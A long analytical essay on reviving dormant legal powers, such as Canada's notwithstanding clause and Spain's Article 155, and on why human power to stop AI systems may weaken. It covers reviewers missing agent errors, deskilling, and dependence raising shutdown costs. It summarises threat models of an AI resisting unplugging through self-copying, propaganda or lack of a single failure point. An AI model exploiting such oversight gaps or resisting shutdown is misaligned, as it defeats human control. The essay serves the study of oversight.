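In 2008 Richard Albert, who developed the test for constitutional desuetude that lawyers apply to Canadian disallowance, wrote in *Advisory Review* that the notwithstanding clause was "beyond rehabilitation or revival". He explained its disuse by path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones harder. Quebec's early uses damaged the clause's reputation. Each government that then avoided it strengthened the expectation that others would too, and people came to assume that the courts had decided rights questions correctly and that legislatures were wrong to override them.

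The title of Albert's 2018 chapter, *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause—and How to Revive It*, implies that the clause had fallen into disuse but could be revived. By the time the chapter came out in October 2018, Saskatchewan had already used the clause, and Ontario had introduced a bill that would have done so.

Albert's explanation is better than his forecast, because path dependence can also produce a sudden revival. Suppose the first government to use an avoided power suffers 10 units of political damage, and each use that goes well reduces the damage to the next government by 2. Five governments would gain 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3 units from using it. The government that gains 11 goes first. The damage falls to 8, so the government that gains 9 follows, and eventually all five have used the power. But if the largest gain were 9.5 instead of 11, nobody would go first and the power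 would appear to have lost its force. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small change in one government's situation can end decades of disuse.

### The return of the clause after 2018

Saskatchewan was the first province to bring Canada's notwithstanding clause back into use, on an issue where it had plenty of support. In 2017 a judge ruled that the province could not pay for non-Catholic pupils to attend Catholic schools. Many families would have had to move their children, so the government passed a law in 2018 that used the clause to keep the funding. An appeal court later reversed the ruling, so Saskatchewan had not needed the clause.

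In September 2018, Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, tried to use the notwithstanding clause on a more divisive issue. His plan to cut Toronto's city council nearly in half during an election campaign had been blocked by a judge's ruling. Ford introduced a bill to override it, then dropped the bill when an appeal court suspended the ruling. In 2021, Ontario used the clause to restore limits on political advertising by outside groups. The Supreme Court struck down those limits in 2025 because they violated the right to vote, which the clause cannot override.

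Quebec used the notwithstanding clause in 2019 for Bill 21, which bans religious symbols for some public employees, and renewed the declaration in 2024. It also used the clause for a 2022 law restricting the use of English. The BCCLA, a civil liberties group that opposes these laws, lists two extensions of the ban, in 2025 and spring 2026, that also rely on the clause. Saskatchewan used it again in 2023, after a judge suspended a policy requiring parents' consent before schools use a new name or pronouns for a pupil under 16. Quebec's long use of the clause had given other provinces a precedent to cite, and Saskatchewan's justice minister asked why critics accused the province of rewriting the rules when it used the same power as Quebec.

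In CPSA's *2026 John McMenemy Prize* (2026), the jury summarizes Geoffrey Sigalet and Dave Snow's argument that provinces revived the notwithstanding clause because courts were striking down more provincial laws and conservative provincial governments were increasingly in conflict with a Liberal federal government. The Supreme Court ruled against the province in 6 of the 29 Charter cases it heard about provincial laws from 1991 to 2000, and in 8 of 13 from 2011 to 2020. Losing more often gave provinces a reason to use the clause, and the conflict with Ottawa let premiers present its use as standing up for the province.

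Thirteen cases are few, and since 1988 provinces have used the clause only after losing in lower courts or before any court has ruled, never against a Supreme Court decision. This still fits the explanation if governments no longer expect to win on appeal. The partisan conflict probably explains more, because it accounts for why the revival spread among conservative governments in particular and why their voters tolerated it.

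### Ontario's retreat and Alberta's success

On 3 November 2022 Ontario passed a law that imposed a contract on about 55,000 school workers, including caretakers and teaching assistants, and banned them from striking, with fines of up to 4,000 Canadian dollars a day. The province used the notwithstanding clause to stop them from challenging the law under the Charter. The workers walked out the next day anyway. Many schools closed, and other unions, including some that had supported Premier Doug Ford, prepared to join them.

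Ford offered on 7 November to repeal the law if the strike ended, and the union agreed. A week later the legislature repealed the law and deemed it never to have been in force. Ontario had used a valid power correctly, but it could not keep schools open without the workers it was trying to compel, even if it fined all of them.

Alberta did much the same in October 2025, when about 51,000 teachers were on strike. It passed a law that ordered them back to work and imposed a contract, and it used the clause to protect that law. Unions again talked of a general strike, but the teachers returned to work. In December Alberta used the clause for three laws about transgender people. Groups affected by Alberta's laws have challenged them in court (Koshan, 2026).

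Disuse does not easily explain the different outcomes. Ontario had used the clause the year before it repealed its 2022 law, whereas Alberta had not used it for 25 years. How well the unions could organize, and how long they thought the public would support them, probably mattered more. Ontario's failure did not discourage other governments for long. By 2026, five provinces had used or tried to use the clause 12 times since 2018, and public pressure had forced the repeal of only Ontario's 2022 law.

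### The Supreme Court's ruling on Bill 21

On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld Quebec's ban on religious symbols in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had validly used the notwithstanding clause. All seven struck down the ban on face coverings for members of the provincial legislature because it breached the members' democratic rights.

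Opponents had asked the Court to find unwritten limits on the clause. Chief Justice Richard Wagner, quoted in CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026), replied that legislatures, not courts, judge the merits of using it. Its use requires neither a pressing reason nor "the existence of a prior judicial decision". On this view, neither Chrétien's expectation that the clause would be a safety valve nor most governments' decades-long practice of treating it as a last resort is legally binding. Leonid Sirota, in Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), notes that only a narrow majority rejected such limits. He welcomes their rejection, though he dislikes the clause.

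The judges also split over section 28 of the Charter, which guarantees rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". Bill 21 particularly affects Muslim women who wear headscarves. A majority of four treated section 28 as a guide to interpreting other rights, so it did not block the override. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, objects that the drafters originally made section 28 subject to the override, then removed that wording after women's groups campaigned against it. The removal is strong evidence of what the drafters intended, and it is hard to explain under the majority's reading.

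It is less clear whether judges may declare that a law breaches the Charter while the clause keeps it in force. A declaration would leave the law operating but make using the clause more embarrassing. CBA National reports a four-to-three majority in favour of allowing declarations. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the Court settled the question. Three judges ruled declarations out and three issued one. The seventh, Sheilah Martin, would have issued one if she had not already found the law invalid under section 28. Two of the three who issued one would also have struck the law down on other grounds, so Hartery thinks only one judge had to decide the question.

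Martin left the Court three days after the ruling. In March 2027, nine judges will hear an appeal over Saskatchewan's pronoun law. The appeal mainly concerns declarations, and three of the judges have not yet given a view. Meanwhile, lawyers interviewed in Mach's *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (2026) expect more challenges to laws that use the clause. Macfarlane hopes that declarations will discourage reckless uses. They might, especially shortly before an election or a renewal, but Quebec's voters re-elected the government that passed Bill 21 when the law was already known to override Charter rights.

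### Section 35 of the Scotland Act

The Scotland Act 1998 created the Scottish Parliament and left some subjects, called reserved matters, to the United Kingdom. Section 35 lets a British minister stop a Scottish bill from going for royal assent, even if the Scottish Parliament has the authority to pass it. The minister can do this to protect defence, national security or international obligations. The minister can also block a bill that modifies the law as it applies to reserved matters, if he or she has reasonable grounds to believe that this would harm the operation of that law. The minister normally has four weeks after the bill passes to act and must give reasons.

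Nobody used section 35 until January 2023, when Alister Jack, the Secretary of State for Scotland, blocked a bill that would have made it easier for people to change their legal sex. The Scottish Parliament had passed the bill by 86 votes to 39 the previous month. It would have removed the need for a medical diagnosis and lowered the minimum age from 18 to 16. Jack argued that the bill would interfere with equality law, which is mostly a reserved matter and applies across Great Britain. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, called his decision an attack on the Scottish Parliament.

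The Scottish government challenged the order in court, arguing mainly that Jack simply disliked the policy. In December 2023 the judge, Lady Haldane, ruled that the order was lawful. She treated section 35 as part of the devolution settlement, not an intrusion into it, and found that Jack had given adequate reasons. The two governments had earlier agreed a memorandum describing powers of this kind as a last resort, but the memorandum did not add a condition to the statute. The Scottish government did not appeal, and the bill has not become law.

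British governments had made no order for twenty-four years, but that was poor evidence of a rule against making one. They had usually been able to settle disagreements with Edinburgh by negotiating, or by asking the Supreme Court whether a bill was within the Scottish Parliament's powers. Jack also chose a favourable case, because polls suggested that most Scots opposed important parts of the bill, so Sturgeon could not easily turn the dispute into a popular defence of devolution. Blocking a widely supported bill would have been a harder test of the power.

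### Article 155 of Spain's constitution

Article 155 of Spain's constitution applies when a self-governing region fails to meet its legal obligations or seriously harms the general interest. The national government must first send the region's president a formal demand. If the reply is unsatisfactory and an absolute majority of the Senate agrees, the government may take the "necessary measures" to make the region comply. The constitution does not list these measures. The drafters borrowed the idea from Article 37 of Germany's constitution, which no German government has used.

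Spain's government had taken the first step in 1989, when it sent a formal demand to the Canary Islands, which had refused to make required cuts to certain import duties. The islands gave way, apparently because of the threat, and the government never had to go to the Senate.

In Catalonia, the threat to use Article 155 of the Spanish constitution failed. The regional government held an independence referendum on 1 October 2017, although the Constitutional Court had suspended it. The prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, demanded that the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, say whether he had declared independence, and Puigdemont gave no clear answer. On 27 October the Catalan parliament voted for independence, and the Senate approved Rajoy's measures under Article 155 by 214 votes to 47. Rajoy dismissed the whole Catalan government, dissolved the regional parliament and called an election for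 21 December.

Most civil servants and regional police continued to work and took instructions from Madrid, although many people had expected them to resist. Puigdemont left for Belgium, while several of his colleagues went to prison to await trial. Even the parties that had supported independence took part in the election, and so accepted in practice that Rajoy could call it. They won 70 of the 135 seats, while Rajoy's party fell from 11 to 4. Direct rule ended in June 2018 when a new Catalan government took office, and in 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld nearly all of the measures. Article 155 had restored legal control of the region but had done little to reduce support for independence.

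### A quiet refusal in British Columbia

In the British Columbia election of May 2017, the governing Liberals won 43 of the 87 seats, the New Democrats 41 and the Greens 3. The Greens agreed to support a New Democratic government. The premier, Christy Clark, stayed in office to face the new legislature and lost a confidence vote by 44 to 42 on 29 June. That evening she asked the lieutenant governor, Judith Guichon, for another election. Guichon refused and invited the New Democratic leader, John Horgan, to form a government.

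The law gave Guichon the power to dissolve the legislature when she saw fit, but it set no criteria for refusing a premier's request to do so. The best-known Canadian precedent, Lord Byng's refusal in 1926, had ended badly for him. Guichon's refusal caused little trouble. Clark accepted it immediately and soon left politics, and Horgan governed for three years before calling an election himself.

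The most important difference from the 1975 dismissal in Australia was that Horgan could win votes in the elected chamber. Fraser could not, so Kerr had to dissolve the House that had rejected Fraser. Horgan's majority was tiny, and Clark argued that the legislature would not function once one of Horgan's members became Speaker. But the last election had been held only seven weeks earlier, and Guichon could reasonably let the new members try before calling another. A Liberal member later agreed to serve as Speaker, which eased the problem.

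Guichon's decision also surprised nobody, because Clark had already lost the confidence vote and lawyers and journalists had openly discussed for weeks what the lieutenant governor should do. Clark could not remove her, because the federal government controls the appointment of lieutenant governors. Guichon therefore had none of Kerr's reasons for secrecy. She had refused a request, which left the outcome to elected members, whereas Kerr had removed a prime minister who still had a majority in the House.

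### Comparing the revivals

| Power and year of return | Years unused | Clarity of the text | Who gained | Did those affected obey? | Further uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notwithstanding clause outside Quebec, 2018 | 18 | Clear | Provincial governments | Mostly, but not in Ontario in 2022 | Many |
| Section 35, 2023 | 24 (first use) | Clear power, disputed conditions | British government | Yes | Apparently none |
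| Article 155, 2017 | 39 (first full use) | Clear procedure, vague measures | Spanish government | Mostly | None |
| Refusing a dissolution in British Columbia, 2017 | 91, counting from Byng | Clear power, unwritten limits | New Democrats and Greens | Yes | Apparently none |

The length of disuse does not predict how well a power worked when it returned. The refusal in British Columbia had the oldest precedent and met the least resistance. In all four cases the power was in a legal text that nobody had repealed. Opponents challenged every revival except British Columbia's in court, and judges applied the text and gave little weight to disuse. A clear text may be necessary for a revival, but it is not enough, since no cabinet has revived Canada's power to disallow provincial laws, which is just as clearly written.

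The number of people who have to cooperate seems to matter more. Jack's order required only that one Scottish official not send a bill for assent. Guichon needed Clark to leave and Horgan to take over, and both were willing. Rajoy needed thousands of Catalan officials, but they could comply by continuing their ordinary jobs, and they risked dismissal or prosecution if they refused. Ontario needed 55,000 people to do work they had just decided to stop doing. A dormant power is easier to revive when using it blocks something than when it requires large numbers of unwilling people to act.

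Revival also depends on what the person using the power stands to gain or lose. Premiers who used the notwithstanding clause got the policies they wanted, and most kept the support of their voters. A head of state has no voters and gains nothing personally, which may be one reason why British Columbia's refusal needed such favourable conditions. The notwithstanding clause is also easier to revive because any of ten provincial legislatures can use it, so one bold government can show the rest that it is safe, whereas only one minister at a time can use section 35.

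Section 35 and Article 155 went unused mostly because serious occasions to use them were rare, so their successful revival is weak evidence about powers whose holders keep declining to act. The notwithstanding clause is better evidence, since governments outside Quebec had repeatedly accepted court rulings that they could have overridden. Its return shows that a power its holders have chosen not to use can come back when using it becomes less politically damaging. But Quebec had never entirely stopped using the clause, and a power that every holder has avoided might be harder to recover.

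Revivals are also hard to learn from because holders choose when to attempt them. Suppose that 100 powers have gone unused for decades and that 40 of them would still work. Their holders have a fair idea which ones those are, and they try 10 of the 40 but only 2 of the other 60. An observer would see 10 successes in 12 attempts, or 83 percent, although only 40 percent of the powers were usable. The real proportions are unknown, but the success rate of revivals almost certainly overstates the share of unused powers that still work, because a failed attempt is humiliating and holders try to avoid one.

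Some failed attempts to use a dormant power leave a record, such as Ontario's 2022 law and Alberta's sterilization bill, but many others probably do not. A minister might privately ask whether officials would carry out an order, hear that they would not, and drop the idea. The minister then knows that the power no longer works, while outsiders see only that it went unused for another year.

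## How rare intervention weakens the people who must intervene

Even when a power is valid and others would obey, somebody has to decide to use it and carry it out. That person may not notice when to act, know what to do, or feel entitled to do it. Long disuse could cause any of these failures, and so could working with a machine that is usually right. Most of the recent evidence is about the second cause. The two need separating, because any loss of practice in a head of state who never dismisses anyone is not due to automation.

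### Noticing rare events

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of them did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

If one image in 100 contains a target, someone who always answers "no" without looking is right 99 percent of the time, so people have little reason to search for long. Experimenters who let people correct their last answer found that they could catch their own mistakes, which suggests that some had seen the target but answered too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Both explanations may be right,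 but a chance to correct an answer helps only people who saw the target.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as hard to reduce. People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer in mammograms than cancer itself. Similarly, a company may deal with AI incidents every week without ever having seen the kind that calls for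 a shutdown.

The people in these experiments worked without help from a machine, so the results bear more directly on disuse than most of the evidence does. But the experimenters varied how often an occasion to act arose, rather than how often people acted on one. Years without an occasion may therefore make the holder of a power worse at recognizing the next one, so the power could become less usable even while its reputation stays intact.

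### Checking the work of AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent, an AI system that writes, edits and runs software on a user's instructions. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct. In another third it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in the rest it passed them but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

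A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and over the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the result is only suggestive. Advanced programmers in the language used caught 57 percent of hidden defects and beginners caught 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

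Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran a larger test. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one ordinary permission request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

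The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Boredom or the habit of approving one safe command after another could explain it, but the study cannot separate the two.

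In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. People also reject 39 percent of its proposed plans, so they are willing to overrule it on questions they consider worth their attention. Their position closely resembles that of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior.

### Losing the skill to act

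In the 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, people must still step in when it fails, but they no longer do the work that taught them how. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was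 introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

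The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Doctors may also have looked less carefully because they were busier. Including examinations with AI, the study covers 795 colonoscopies before the change and 1,382 after it, even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre.

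A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

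The Norwegian researchers planned their comparison in advance and their trial lasted much longer, so it deserves at least as much weight as the Polish study. But it was small, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. During the measurement period, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, though it covered only six people. These studies suggest that deskilling is a real possibility, but they do not establish it.

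None of them concerns the disuse of an override. The doctors still examined patients every day, but they may have lost the habit of searching without help. The closest parallel is an operator who has to do a system's work by hand after stopping it. An operator may also need a great deal of skill to judge whether to stop the system, although pressing the button takes almost none.

Knowledge of the subject helps people deal with an agent that has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using AI to rate users' expertise and the outcomes. When sessions ran into trouble, experts reached verified success in 15 percent of them and novices in 4 percent. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of these sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7 percent. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions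 about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, so they practise the first kind of judgement much more than the second. Nobody has measured whether this imbalance makes them worse at stopping an agent.

### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), citing press reports of the surveillance video, recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

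About 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. All of them had the right to stop the escalator and could have done it in a second. Some may have thought the button was for staff, or that they would get into trouble for pressing it. Their hesitation would have been somewhat reasonable, since a sudden stop can injure other riders, as Perez notes.

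But the video cannot show what the riders were thinking. Some may have thought McCluskey was drunk or asleep and not noticed that anything was wrong. Others may not have seen the button or thought of it. The two who pulled at him evidently saw that he needed help and felt free to touch him, so they seem at least as likely to have been unaware of the button as to have felt they had no right to use it.

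The number of people who could act did not help either. If, hypothetically, each of 12 riders had an independent 10 percent chance of pressing the button, the chance that at least one would press it would be 72 percent. If each rider's chance were only 1 percent, because people saw others walk past or assumed that someone else had called for help, the combined chance would be 11 percent. Giving a power to everyone can therefore leave it practically unused. The case is also unusual, since Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

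On 31 July another rider's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station. The person ahead of her pressed the stop button, and she escaped with a hand injury. Elevator World (2026) quotes the transit authority's reminder that any member of the public may press the button. In June the neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) had also told riders to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator. The publicity may have made a difference, but the person who pressed the button was also much closer to the accident than most of the people who passed McCluskey.

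The riders in February had probably never pressed an escalator stop button, so they had no skill or confidence to lose through disuse. Their failure shows that a right can be unusable from the start if the people who hold it have never thought of it as theirs.

### Approvals and interruptions

Users of coding agents can overrule them in at least two ways. They can refuse permission for an action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked both in Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent figures from almost 18,000 sessions that developers chose to make public, covering several agents. In the table, a turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a user's message.

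| Measure | Less experienced users, or earlier | More experienced users, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically, by experience | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts, by experience | 5% | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Public sessions in which an agent wrote over 99% of the code, during 2026 | Under 20% | Over 50% |
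| Public Claude Code turns that the user interrupts, during 2026 | About 4.5% | Little change |

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

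However, people can interrupt an agent more often and still overrule it less often in total. Suppose a user reviews ten actions per turn and refuses each with a probability of 3 percent, the average refusal rate for Claude Code's permission requests. The user will refuse at least one action in 26 percent of turns. If the user switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9 percent of turns, interruptions have gone up, but the user overrules the agent in far fewer turns. The real difference is probably smaller, since many actions never needed permission.

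Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some users stopped it because they already had the help they needed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code required approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, so some users may have switched to automatic approval only because they disliked that setting.

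In the public sessions, by contrast, interruptions stayed about level while developers handed over much more of the work. Developers also objected to the agent's output after about 46 percent of prompts, so they had not become passive. But code from sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Developers evidently did not catch these flaws, even though they kept interrupting at about the same rate. Baumann and colleagues followed a changing group of early adopters over time, so their figures do not contradict Anthropic's finding that the interruption rate rises with experience.

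People can also exercise control without approving or interrupting anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, describes developers setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, which is how people miss hidden defects. In a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 percent of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. This would rely on the agent, rather than the developer, to recognize when a check is needed.

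These measurements concern automation rather than disuse, since people who interrupt one turn in twenty use their override many times a week, mostly over small matters. They stay familiar with the control, but that is weak evidence of whether they would recognize a rare and serious failure. The tests with hidden defects and dangerous commands are better evidence of that, and their results are worse.

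### From individuals to boards and regulators

A company's board or a regulator rarely watches an AI system directly. Its staff read incident reports and test results, and the search experiments are relevant to them because they too are looking for something rare among many harmless cases. If a warning has to pass through three people in turn, and each overlooks or dismisses 30 percent of genuine warnings, only about 34 percent reach the board. Separate routes to the board would improve the odds, unless everyone believed the same misleading report.

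The studies of skill apply less well here. Colonoscopists do the procedure hundreds of times a year and could lose some of their ability within months. A board may face one shutdown decision in a decade, so it has little practised skill to lose. Unlike an individual, it can keep written procedures, hire specialists and hold drills. But it can also lose everything it knew about a power when a few people leave. Kerr, for example, had apparently never heard of the Victorian precedent of 1952.

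Boards and regulators should find it easier than the riders at Davis station to know that they are entitled to act, because a statute or company rule can name them. They also have a chair, an agenda and formal votes, so a worried member can make the others respond. But Perez argues that for a stop to work, people must also agree on what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Both are obvious on an escalator. With an AI system, the engineers who understand it best may be the people whose work the board would stop, and a director with full legal authority may still feel unqualified to overrule them. Directors can also take one another's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

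No study described here tested a board or a regulator, so these comparisons rest on reasoning and a few historical cases. Kerr had already made up his mind when he obtained the Chief Justice's letter, which suggests that a person with legal authority can still want reassurance.

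## How dependence raises the cost of stopping an AI system

Dependence on an AI system is the degree to which stopping it would harm people and institutions. A board may decide not to stop a system it knows is dangerous, even if it knows it has the authority and has engineers ready to carry out the order, because stopping the system would hurt too many people. Dependence can therefore make a stop power useless even though nobody doubts that the power is legal.

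### The evidence needed to justify a stop

Suppose the holder of a stop power thinks there is a chance *q* that a system will cause harm *H* if it keeps running. Stopping it would cost *c*. The holder should stop the system if *qH* is greater than *c*, that is, if *q* is greater than *c*/*H*.

In the invented example below, *H* is 100, and *c* starts at 5 and grows by half each year as more people rely on the system. The last column assumes that *c* is halved by a fallback, which is a tested way of carrying on when the system stops.

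| Years | Cost of stopping | Chance of harm needed | Chance needed with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 17 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 38 | 38% | 19% |
| 7 | 85 | 85% | 43% |
| 8 | 128 | No evidence suffices | 64% |
| 9 | 192 | No evidence suffices | 96% |
| 10 | 288 | No evidence suffices | No evidence suffices |

At the start, a 5 percent chance of harm is almost enough to justify stopping the system. After five years, the holder needs evidence that the chance is 38 percent to justify a stop. After eight years, stopping the system would do more damage than the harm would, so the holder should leave it running even if the harm is certain. The law and the switch have not changed, and the holder has weighed the consequences sensibly every year.

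The fallback delays this outcome by less than two years, because *c* keeps growing at the same rate from a lower starting point. To keep the power usable for longer, the fallback would have to improve as more people adopted the system.

*H* may grow too, since a system with more users and wider access can do more damage. If *H* also grew by half each year, the holder would still need a 5 percent chance of harm to justify stopping the system. If *H* grew by a fifth each year, the holder would need a 15 percent chance after five years and 30 percent after eight. So dependence weakens the power to stop a system only if dependence grows faster than the harm the system could do.

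Time and adoption increase *c*. If nobody adopted a system, an unused power to stop it would stay as easy to use as ever. Disuse matters only because it lets dependence build unchecked. Occasional stops give users a reason to keep an alternative, but they may see no point in paying for one if the service has never stopped.

Evidence of harm also tends to arrive late. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they know more, changing it has become difficult. If those with the power to stop an AI system wait for better evidence, the amount they need to justify stopping it may grow faster than the amount they have.

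The holder may also bear a different share of the costs from everyone else. Suppose a company would bear the whole cost of stopping its system but only a fifth of the harm from letting it run. If the cost of stopping (*c*) is 5 and the harm (*H*) is 100, the chance of harm would have to reach 25 percent before stopping served the company's interests, but only 5 percent before it served society's. Developers can make the same calculation about a regulator. If they see that stopping a system has become too expensive for the regulator, the chance of intervention may fall below the deterrence threshold.

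### Forms of dependence

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. In one of their scenarios, the people in charge recognize that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to do it. They describe four kinds of dependence that could cause this:

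- **Economic:** an organization relies on the system for revenue or to keep up with competitors.
- **Operational:** stopping the system would disrupt infrastructure or essential services.
- **Political:** powerful people have invested in AI and resist limits on it.
- **Psychological:** decision-makers have staked money and reputation on the system, which makes it hard for them to admit that it has a problem.

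Operational dependence makes stopping an AI system more harmful to the public, whereas political dependence mostly makes it harder for the person with the power to stop it, who has to face angry investors. Psychological dependence may not change the consequences of stopping, but may lead that person to underestimate the chance that the system will cause harm. A fallback would do little for an executive who cannot admit a mistake, though it would help a hospital that cannot work without the system.

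In another scenario, regulators or companies relax their safeguards after a period without accidents, although they may only have been lucky. Such a period can therefore make whoever has the power to stop a system less worried about harm, while dependence makes stopping it harder. Barrett and colleagues offer these scenarios as a checklist for people who run AI systems. They tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats, so their work does not show how often dependence prevents a stop in practice.

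Officials at Britain's Foreign Office once asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, he lists six properties, any one of which could be enough to make this difficult. A system may gain power too quickly for people to react, or they may not notice the danger. It may have no single part whose failure would stop it. People may depend on it. It may be able to defend itself, for instance with propaganda or legal protection, and it may spread by copying itself.

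Several of these properties are ordinary goals of engineering and business. Software engineers remove single points of failure so that a service keeps running when a machine breaks, and companies want customers to rely on their products. Sourbut therefore expects developers to build in robustness and dependence without intending to resist a shutdown.

Sourbut compares an AI system that people depend on to a bank that is too big to fail. Removing the system would damage other things people value, which gives them a reason to leave it alone, and they will act to protect those things. A society may therefore never agree to stop the system, even if most of its members would be better off without it. Sourbut expected the earliest resistance to come as much from emotional dependence, and from what he considers misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems, as from economic dependence.

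Stopping an AI system can be more disruptive when several institutions rely on the same model. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that such institutions may all fail together. A deliberate stop would have the same effect, and the competitor an institution would normally use as a backup might rely on the same model. But Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people who delegate work to AI can keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the AI, so delegation does not have to end in a loss of control.

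### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

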